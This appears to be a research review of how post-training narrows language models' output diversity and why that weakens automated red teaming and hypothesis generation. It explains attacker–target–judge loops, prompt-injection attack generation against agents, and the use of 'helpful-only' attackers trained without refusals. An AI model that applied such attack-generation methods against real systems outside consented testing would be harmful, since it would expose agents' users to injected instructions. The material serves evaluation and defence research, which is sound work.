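# How reduced output diversity in aligned models affects automated red teaming and hypothesis generation

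## Why variety matters when a model writes attacks, tests or ideas

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers differ when it is given the same request many times. Chat assistants generally show less of it than the base models they are built from. This does no harm when a task has one right answer, such as converting miles to kilometres. But people now also use models to write attacks that expose weaknesses in other AI systems, write test cases, and propose research ideas, and low diversity may be a serious drawback there because a repeated answer adds nothing.

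### From base model to assistant

Developers make an assistant in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue the opening of a document in any of the ways that similar documents continue, good or bad. Post-training then turns the base model into something that answers questions. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

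Post-training uses much less data than the training before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose base model learned from about 6 trillion word fragments. One line of post-training then used about 2.3 million sample answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. During post-training, developers usually also teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the result an aligned model.

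### Attacker, target and judge

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent, to find faults before hostile outsiders do. Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly leave the writing of attacks to a language model, an approach that Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the loop in four steps:

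1. An attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge, in their case a classifier for harmful text, reads the prompt and the answer and returns the probability that the answer is harmful.
4. A training step treats that probability as a reward and makes high-scoring prompts more likely in the next round.

Yun and colleagues count an attack as successful when the probability exceeds 0.5. The share of attacks that succeed is the attack success rate, which most papers report first. Many systems skip the training step and give a fixed attacker instructions and feedback. When the target is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email or a file system, the judge can often be a program, instead of a model, that checks whether the forbidden action took place.

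In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page, that the agent mistakes for orders. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result, revises, and submits a final version. OpenAI ran this loop with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs in post-training, and used the results both to evaluate GPT-5.6 and to train it. An attacker that tries only a narrow range of attacks can therefore weaken both the safety assessment and what the next model learns.

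Hypothesis generation follows a similar pattern. A model proposes explanations or experiments, which are then filtered by an expert, a second model, a calculation or a laboratory test. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) organises red teaming in this way. Its system states each suspected weakness of an agent as a hypothesis with three parts: a harmful consequence, a method of injection, and the place where the hostile text would appear. In each of eight rounds, two proposer roles each submit up to eight hypotheses. A separate component turns every hypothesis into a concrete test, and the resulting evidence guides the next round.

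In both loops, a strict judge can raise the average quality of the pool, but it cannot add a candidate that the proposer never wrote. Duplicates probably hurt more in research than in red teaming, because a classifier scores an attack in moments, while an experiment may take weeks, so only a few ideas are ever tested.

### Inherited narrowing, refusal and acquired narrowing

A generated set can lack variety for at least three separate reasons, and a study that removes one may leave the others.

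Inherited narrowing is the loss of output diversity that occurs during the generator's own post-training, before it writes any attacks. The attacker in a red-teaming loop is usually a post-trained assistant, because an assistant will follow an instruction to write twenty test cases and a base model may not. Inherited narrowing affects research ideas as much as attacks.

An aligned model may refuse to write attacks at all, a problem particular to harmful subjects. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4, now an old model, refused about 85% of such requests. The rate varies widely between model families. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a refusal rate of 25.27% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the attacker, but no such behaviour in Qwen models. If a model refuses only on some topics, whole categories of attack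 could be missing from the set, however varied its attacks are on other topics.

Researchers have mostly worked around the problem through their choice of attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that earlier studies typically used only models with minimal safety tuning. For some of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but lacks the usual training to refuse. This choice addresses refusal but not the narrowing of outputs inherited from post-training, which such a model has still been through.

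Acquired narrowing is the loss of variety that arises during attack training. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain why it happens in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*: once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, the reward reinforces them, and the objective gives no extra reward for different prompts that work equally well. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three training runs and found that the attackers ended with about 62% of their original variety, while their success rate rose.

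That figure compares each trained attacker with the same model before attack training. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was already a post-trained assistant, so the comparison cannot detect any variety lost in that earlier post-training. A ratio of 1 would have meant that the attacker kept the variety it started with, which may have been low. Before measuring variety, Tava also sensibly discarded any "attack" that opened with a stock refusal, since many near-identical refusals would have made the attacks seem less varied than they were.

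### What a narrow generator misses

A simple calculation gives the cost. Suppose a target has a fixed list of failures, and each attack hits failure i with probability pᵢ. One attack misses that failure with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n independent attacks all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Subtracting from 1 gives the chance that at least one attack finds it, and adding these chances over the whole list gives the average number of distinct failures found:

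Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose two attackers are tested on a target with 20 failures. Every attack triggers exactly one failure, so both attackers have a success rate of 100%. The even attacker triggers each failure with probability 0.05. The skewed attacker triggers one failure with probability 0.81 and each of the other 19 with probability 0.01.

| Attacker | Distinct failures after 20 attacks | After 100 attacks |
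|---|---|---|
| Even | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| Skewed | 4.5 | 13.0 |

Extra sampling recovers much of the loss, but the skewed attacker needs about 97 attacks to find what the even one finds in 20, and about 500 to match what the even one finds in 100. That may be acceptable when attacks take little compute, but it is less so when every attempt requires a full agent run or a person has to read each idea.

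How much sampling helps also depends on how rare a failure is. If each attack has a 0.01 probability of exposing the failure, 100 attacks have a 63% chance of finding it. At 0.0001 the chance is 1%, and at zero no number of attacks will find it. It therefore matters a great deal whether post-training makes unusual answers rarer or removes them for practical purposes.

The formula assumes that attacks are independent, which is false for an attacker that learns from feedback. It also assumes a known list of failures, which nobody has. Ecologists lack such a list too when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies one of their tools to language models, the Good-Turing estimate 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once among n samples. If many kinds have appeared only once,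 there are probably more that have not yet appeared.

In red teaming, a high estimate can mean that the attacker has stopped finding new failures while the target still has many left. After 20 attacks, the skewed attacker will on average have hit about 3.1 failures exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.84. The even attacker will have hit about 7.5 exactly once, which gives 0.62. The skewed attacker looks nearer to completion, although it has found about a third as many failures. The estimate is still correct, because it measures the share of a generator's own output that falls into kinds already seen, and the skewed attacker is about to repeat itself. The related estimate of the total number of kinds also makes the skewed attacker look nearer to completion. Calculated from the average counts, it is about 21 for the even attacker and about 5 for the skewed one, while the true number is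 20.

### Measures of variety

Studies of this subject use several measures, and these can disagree about the same set of texts.

The oldest measures of variety compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n words, and a distinct n-gram score divides the number of different runs by the total number. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word runs, of which three are different, so the score is 0.75. Self-BLEU scores the word runs that each text shares with the others in the set, so identical sentences score 1 and sentences with no words in common score 0. Papers often report one minus the Self-BLEU score so that a higher number means more variety.

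Both fail when outputs paraphrase each other. "Reset my password" and "How can I change a forgotten login code?" make nearly the same request but share no words. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that a score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a post-trained one, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

That second measure was the mean pairwise embedding distance. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when the texts are unrelated. The score is the average distance over all pairs. If three of four outputs are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them, three of the six pairs have distance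 1 and the average is 0.5.

Very different sets of outputs can have the same mean pairwise distance. If 100 outputs consist of two unrelated sentences, each repeated fifty times, the mean distance is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 for 100 different outputs in which every pair is half-similar, though the first set contains two ideas and the second a hundred related ones. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate three properties that such a score combines: how many groups a set contains (variety), how evenly the items are spread across them (balance), and how far apart the groups are (disparity). They varied each property separately in artificial and natural data and tested 21 measures. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of them, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties.

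The Vendi score handles the example better. It is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all K outputs after the table is divided by K. *The Vendi Score* (2022) interprets the result as an effective number, so a set that scores 5 is as diverse as five completely dissimilar items. The two repeated sentences score 2, and the hundred half-similar outputs score about 19. The score cannot exceed the number of outputs, so values from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. It also depends on the encoder. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between the Vendi score and the mean distance is not independent confirmation when both use the same embeddings.

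All these measures describe how much outputs differ from one another, not how many of a target's failures they expose. Five very dissimilar attacks score well on each measure and may still miss most of those failures. Hong and colleagues raised this objection to simply making an attacker's output more random. Trained attackers can also inflate the scores. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites evidence that attackers rewarded for variety in wording or embeddings achieve it by changing letter case and adding irrelevant opening words.

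Changing an attack's letter case does not increase a count of categories, because the attack stays in the same category. Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as the fraction of a published catalogue's entries for which at least one attack succeeded. Their catalogue has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Coverage does not measure balance across categories, for which He and colleagues use two other metrics. Normalised entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ divided by the logarithm of the number of categories, where pₖ is the share of findings in category k. It runs from 0, when all findings fall into one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly. The Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ pₖ², is the chance that two findings drawn at random belong to different categories. The two attackers in the table have normalised entropies of 1 and 0.35, and Gini-Simpson indices of 0.95 and 0.34.

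These measures depend on the list of categories, so a failure that fits none of them isn't counted. A technique that worked once by luck also counts as much as one that works every time. Entropy scores change with the number of categories used to normalize them. An attacker that divides its findings evenly between two of twenty categories scores 1 if the analyst counts only the categories it reached, and 0.23 if the analyst counts all twenty.

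The most direct measure is the number of distinct verified failures. He and colleagues count each combination of consequence, method and place once, however many attacks achieve it. They count it only after fixed checks confirm that the harm occurred and the record of the run links it to the injected text. Three differently worded emails that produce the same unauthorised payment by the same method count as one failure, while the same method used in an email and in a calendar entry counts as two. The number rises with finer categories and a larger budget, and it cannot show what share of the failures remains undiscovered unless the total is known.

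### High success with low coverage

Damianakis and Psounis define a target's robustness by the class of attack technique it withstands least well. For each class, they take the share of scenarios that the target survives against the best attacker confined to that class, and the lowest share is the target's robustness. An evaluation that tries only some classes can therefore overstate robustness, possibly by a lot, but can never understate it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to keep to a single technique. The general attacker could also have used that technique but evidently did not exploit it fully.

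He and colleagues show that a higher success rate can come with far fewer vulnerabilities found. A version of their system, ASPIRE, that only refined promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A version that only looked for new attacks succeeded in 40.0% of tests but found 81. A developer choosing between these two versions by success rate would have picked the one that missed most of the vulnerabilities. The complete system, which does both, succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96.

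The same mistake can distort the choice of a defence. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, the defence PI-Guard cut ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON cut it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.

Automated red teaming needs attacks that are both varied and successful. *OpenRT* (2026) compared attack methods and found that one broke GPT-5.2 in 97.5% of cases but had a diversity score of only 0.174, while a method from the high-diversity group succeeded in 11.0%. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues had already observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier methods achieved either variety or success, but rarely both.

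When successful attacks become training data, the defended model can remain vulnerable to the kinds of attack they leave out. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added machine-written attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's safety training. The success rate of a family of attacks absent from the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

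## Theory: why post-training concentrates a model's outputs

Researchers have traced the loss of variety to the objective that reinforcement learning maximises, the tastes of the people who rate answers, the way training updates a model, and training on a narrow set of sample answers. These causes can act together, and the last one involves no reward.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model

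Reinforcement learning on its own would push a model towards anything that scores well, including gibberish that happens to fool the scoring rule. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the version they had before this stage of training. Training then looks for the model p that maximises

average reward under p − β·KL(p‖p_ref)

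where p_ref is the reference model and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p_ref(x)], summed over all outputs x. It is 0 when both models give every output the same probability, and it rises as p favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces.

This problem has an exact solution. Writing r(x) for the reward of output x and collecting the terms turns the objective into

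−β Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / (p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between p and a second distribution, the one proportional to p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β). A divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions match. The best p is therefore

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula also holds for whole kinds of output if everything within a kind earns the same reward.

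Suppose the reference model produces two kinds of output, A and B, equally often, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. After training, A is exp(0.1/β) times as likely as B. At β = 0.1, A is about 2.7 times as likely, and B makes up 27% of outputs. At β = 0.02, A is about 148 times as likely, and B falls to 0.7%. Only the reward gap relative to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

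Yun and colleagues use the same objective for their attacker, so the example also describes two kinds of attack that the judge scores at 1.0 and 0.9. At the lower β, the trained attacker almost stops writing the second kind, although it works nearly as well.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. That is correct, but the remaining probability may be too small to help much in practice. When the weaker kind of output has a probability of 0.7%, a batch of 100 outputs has about a 49% chance of including it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, the same gap of 0.1 makes the better output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the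 other, and no feasible amount of sampling would find the weaker one.

### How a majority preference becomes near-certainty

Many rewards are learned from people's comparisons of two answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, chooses rewards so that the odds of raters preferring answer a to answer b equal exp(r(a) − r(b)). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, substitute these rewards into the formula for the optimum. For two answers, the optimum is proportional to p_ref(x)·s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer answer x. Direct preference optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

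Slocum and colleagues report that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to between the 10th and 100th power. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model gives equally often, then at β = 0.1 the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55% majority becomes odds of about 7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 500 million to 1 at β = 0.01.

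This concentration is sometimes useful. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error, which a model can reduce by following the majority. But following the majority doesn't help a red team that wants both kinds of attack.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, although removing it would reduce variety further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. The penalty combines a bonus for spreading probability widely with a pull towards outputs that are likely under the reference model, and its weight, β, controls both. Slocum and colleagues gave the bonus its own weight, α. At α = 1, the optimum gives each answer probability in proportion to its support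 among raters, adjusted for how likely the answer is under the reference model. In their experiments, a setting between the standard one and α = 1 worked best, because quality began to fall when the bonus was large.

Those leanings can be strong. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and 60% of raters prefer the rarer one. Even at β = 1, the optimal model gives the preferred answer only about 14% of the time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) drew random pairs of answers from two small models. The reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair, while the reward model was much less one-sided. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible, since every extra word lowers a text's probability. If so, some of the imbalance reflects the length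 of the answers rather than how common their ideas are.

### Typicality bias in the ratings

So far the reward has reflected what raters think of an answer's quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters also favour text simply because it is familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to judge easily read statements as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to the text, and write the reward as

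r(x) = r_true(x) + α·ln p_ref(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias (unrelated to the α of Slocum and colleagues). They also include a noise term, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out.

Putting this reward into the optimum gives p_ref(x)·exp(r_true(x)/β)·exp(α·ln p_ref(x)/β). The last factor equals p_ref(x) raised to the power α/β, so the whole expression becomes

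p(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(1+α/β)·exp(r_true(x)/β)

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raters consider them equally good on their merits, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The third answer was 40% as common as the first and is now about 6% as common.

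To test whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher likelihood tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When the first answer's likelihood relative to the second's rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the first answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

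They then examined four more preference datasets with five base models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness score, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. In addition, GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so that dataset cannot show a human bias. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may well assign clear writing a higher probability.

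The estimates of α also do not give the exponent directly, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment), whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, an estimate of 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of about 0.003 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03 for 200-token answers and about 1.6 for ten-token answers, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters tend to prefer typical text, but it does not show that this preference explains most of the lost variety.

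### When the objective itself has a narrow solution

GX-Chen and colleagues make a more general claim: with commonly used settings, a model that solved the training problem perfectly would still lack variety. Their argument compares two outputs under the optimum:

ln[p(x₁)/p(x₂)] = ln[p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂)] + [r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β

They call a solution diverse if every high-reward output has a high probability, and identify two common conditions under which that fails. In the first, rewards vary and β is small, so the last term dominates and the highest-reward output gets nearly all the probability.

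The second condition arises when a program checks the answers and gives every correct one a reward of 1, as is usual in mathematics. The last term is then zero, so correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct method was nine times as common as another, it stays so. The optimum therefore preserves the existing variety among correct answers but adds none, which makes "designed to mode collapse" a fair description of the first condition but a rather strong one for the second.

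An obvious remedy is to change the type of penalty. Many researchers describe the standard penalty, the "reverse" KL divergence, as mode-seeking, meaning that it only lightly penalises a model for omitting some of the reference model's outputs. The "forward" version, KL(p_ref‖p), swaps the two models and penalises such omissions heavily. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider the field's focus on the reverse version an oversight, and propose other divergences to stop models from getting worse at solving problems when allowed several attempts.

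GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. For equal rewards they are right, since both versions preserve the reference ratios. For unequal rewards, however, their own formula for the forward penalty gives a much milder result in the example of two kinds of output:

| β | Weaker kind's share, reverse KL | Weaker kind's share, forward KL |
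|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 0.5% |

At the smallest β, the weaker kind would probably appear at least once in a few hundred samples under the forward penalty, but it would practically never appear under the reverse penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

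Their remedy raises the reward of good but rare answers by just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. At β = 0.1, an answer nine times rarer than the most common good one receives an extra 0.22. Many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. The benefit was less clear on open-ended chat prompts. With the forward penalty, the average number of distinct answers rose to 4.62, from 3.96 under a standard method, but a measure based on embeddings stayed at 0.193, below the untrained model's 0.220.

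### Why equally good answers can still drift apart

The number experiment does not quite fit the formula. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between 1 and 2, so it cannot explain a run that settles on the less common number. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. In a simplified model with no penalty, they show that the log of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

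pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so common outcomes gain faster.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The rate is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the gap widens even though the two answers are equally good. If they had started with equal probabilities, chance in the early samples could have decided which one became more likely. The gap widens more slowly as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of the correct answers shrinks towards zero.

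Sinha and colleagues correct for this by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch. In a two-dimensional grid task with four equally good regions, the standard method concentrated on one region, while the corrected method covered all four. The correction reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

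A penalty can limit this drift, but not every developer uses one. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the closed-form account of reinforcement learning holds only when the penalty is used, and Karouzos and colleagues note that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage had none. Without a penalty, if several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, and how many the model keeps producing depends on the course of training.

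### Narrow sample answers

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs without any reward, because a model that perfectly learns the sample answers reproduces their distribution, whether narrow or wide. Karouzos and colleagues found the largest early loss of diversity in a line of Olmo 3 models whose sample answers came from only two teacher models.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same, which is 1 minus the Gini-Simpson index. Dividing the model's probability by the target population's gives a ratio that is 1 when the two are equally varied and 2 when the model has half as many effective choices. In the typicality example, cubing the probabilities gives a ratio of about 1.7.

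Four small assistants fine-tuned on people's answers to three large social surveys all reached median ratios close to 1 once they had enough data. Three of them had started between 1.6 and 2.9. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from above and below. Fine-tuning therefore does not inherently narrow a model, and varied data can restore variety that earlier training removed.

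Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the coincidence probabilities of the target and the model differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. This bound is loose for small divergences. If the target has 20 equally likely answers and the divergence is 0.01, the bound allows the model to have as few as about 7 effective answers.

### From the trained task to attacks and hypotheses

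All these derivations concern the prompts and rewards used in training. Rewards based on ratings of everyday answers don't cover tasks such as listing ways to mislead an email agent or proposing rival explanations of a laboratory result. But a model uses the same weights for every request, so training that narrows its outputs on jokes and summaries could well narrow them on these tasks too. The formulas do not predict by how much.

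The theory applies more directly to acquired narrowing, because training rewards the attacks themselves. But it describes the optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the reference model's influence on the result but cannot remove it, because the optimum itself is skewed.

An ordinary assistant has also had safety training. If refusals earn the highest reward on harmful requests, the formula predicts more refusals, but it does not determine how varied the attacks it writes are when it complies.

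Even the direction of the typicality effect is uncertain for hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from ratings of general helpfulness. Experts looking for new ideas might rate familiar ones lower, which would make α negative. The exponent would then fall below 1, and training on the experts' ratings would spread probability more evenly across hypotheses.

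## Base and post-trained checkpoints compared

Researchers measure how much variety post-training removes by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save after each stage of training. Checkpoints in a series share the same architecture and pretraining, so differences between them come from the later stages. It is harder to separate the effects of a training method from those of its data, because developers usually change both from one stage to the next.

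An early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023), found that reinforcement learning from human feedback produced less varied summaries than supervised fine-tuning did. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) note in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* that the drop was larger among answers to a single prompt than across answers to different prompts. A red team needs varied answers to a single prompt when it repeats one request many times. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found base models more varied than aligned ones, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported very uniform answers from aligned models of many families and sizes.

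### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tried to locate the loss by comparing 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other twelve belong to three lines of training:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by two teacher models, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning.
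- **Instruct** answers directly. It began as a copy of Think's first checkpoint and then went through the same three stages with different data, including sample answers from several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. Most tasks had 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's written reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows how much mean pairwise embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

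| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with nearly the same output diversity, but they lose it at different stages. Think lost most of its variety while learning from its two teachers, which left little for preference optimization to remove. Instruct lost a substantial part later. The −38% for Instruct is a net figure because its training started from a checkpoint that had already lost 62%. On the median task, the broader sample answers restored 40% of that loss. This suggests that better data can partly undo the narrowing, but it does not show how the same data would have affected a fresh base model.

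Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Think kept 62% of the base model's variety on geometry problems, but only 20% to 22% on a set of news summaries, questions about common misconceptions, and conversations about contested values. No single training stage always narrows the outputs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, preference optimization restored 21 points of variety to Instruct before reinforcement learning removed 37.

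The average Vendi score for 16 answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished assistants. Wording nevertheless became more varied on ten of the 15 tasks in both Think and Instruct. Someone skimming these answers could easily mistake new phrasing for new content.

On the conversations about values, the embeddings of Think's answers had moved close together, but the answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, according to a classifier that detects contradictions between texts. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these answers expressed different positions or were merely inconsistent.

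All the models used the same temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. This temperature was lower than the one recommended for the base model and reduced that model's variety by about 11%, far too little to explain the losses in the table.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when it starts from a base model. Most of the RL-Zero models learned much less than the assistants, and a model that has changed little retains variety more easily. On GSM8K, those models answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, but chose Think's and Instruct's in 97% of comparisons.

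### Answers without written reasoning

Think and Instruct also differ in format, since only Think writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning could in principle make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each of Think's responses with an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer immediately.

They concluded that this recovered no variety. Their figures support this for twelve of the tasks, where the average change was very close to zero, but not for the three summarisation tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, the mean distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, but the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%. On one set of news articles, that share fell from 98% to 50%. Much of the regained variety may therefore have consisted of bad summaries.

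The result supports the view that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and does not depend on the output format. It is not conclusive, because a model trained to reason has little practice answering without reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues also did not measure how varied the reasoning itself was. Still, a red team should probably not expect more varied attacks just from switching off an assistant's reasoning.

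An experiment by Sumita and colleagues fits this view. They joined the lower layers of an aligned model to the upper layers of its base model, using Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Almost every combination produced answers more varied in meaning than the aligned model's. Variety generally fell towards the aligned model's level as they took more layers from that model.

### Other model families and sizes

The Olmo 3 results rely heavily on embeddings. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety without embeddings in the earlier OLMo 2 family. Their score depends on how well a base model can predict one answer given the others. Answers that share a pattern are easier to predict, so they score lower. A second factor lowers the score of text to which the base model assigns a low probability even without the other answers as context, so that random characters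 do not count as variety.

The score fell at every stage, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization to reinforcement learning. This gives the Olmo 3 results some independent support. But the score also has weaknesses. In one artificial test, Khoriaty and colleagues found that it was higher for a set of scrambled texts than for a set of coherent ones.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, whereas larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. They compared base models with their official assistants at four sizes in each of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model wrote stories that opened with "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story one-word labels for eight features, such as genre,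 location and the main character's name, and the researchers measured variety by the entropy of these labels. Prompts that asked for variety reduced the gap between base models and assistants but did not close it.

Springer and colleagues think larger models fit the narrow sample answers more closely. In their training runs, outputs were less varied when the model fit the sample answers more closely or was trained on more of them. A team that picks the largest assistant in a family as its attacker may therefore get stronger attacks but fewer kinds.

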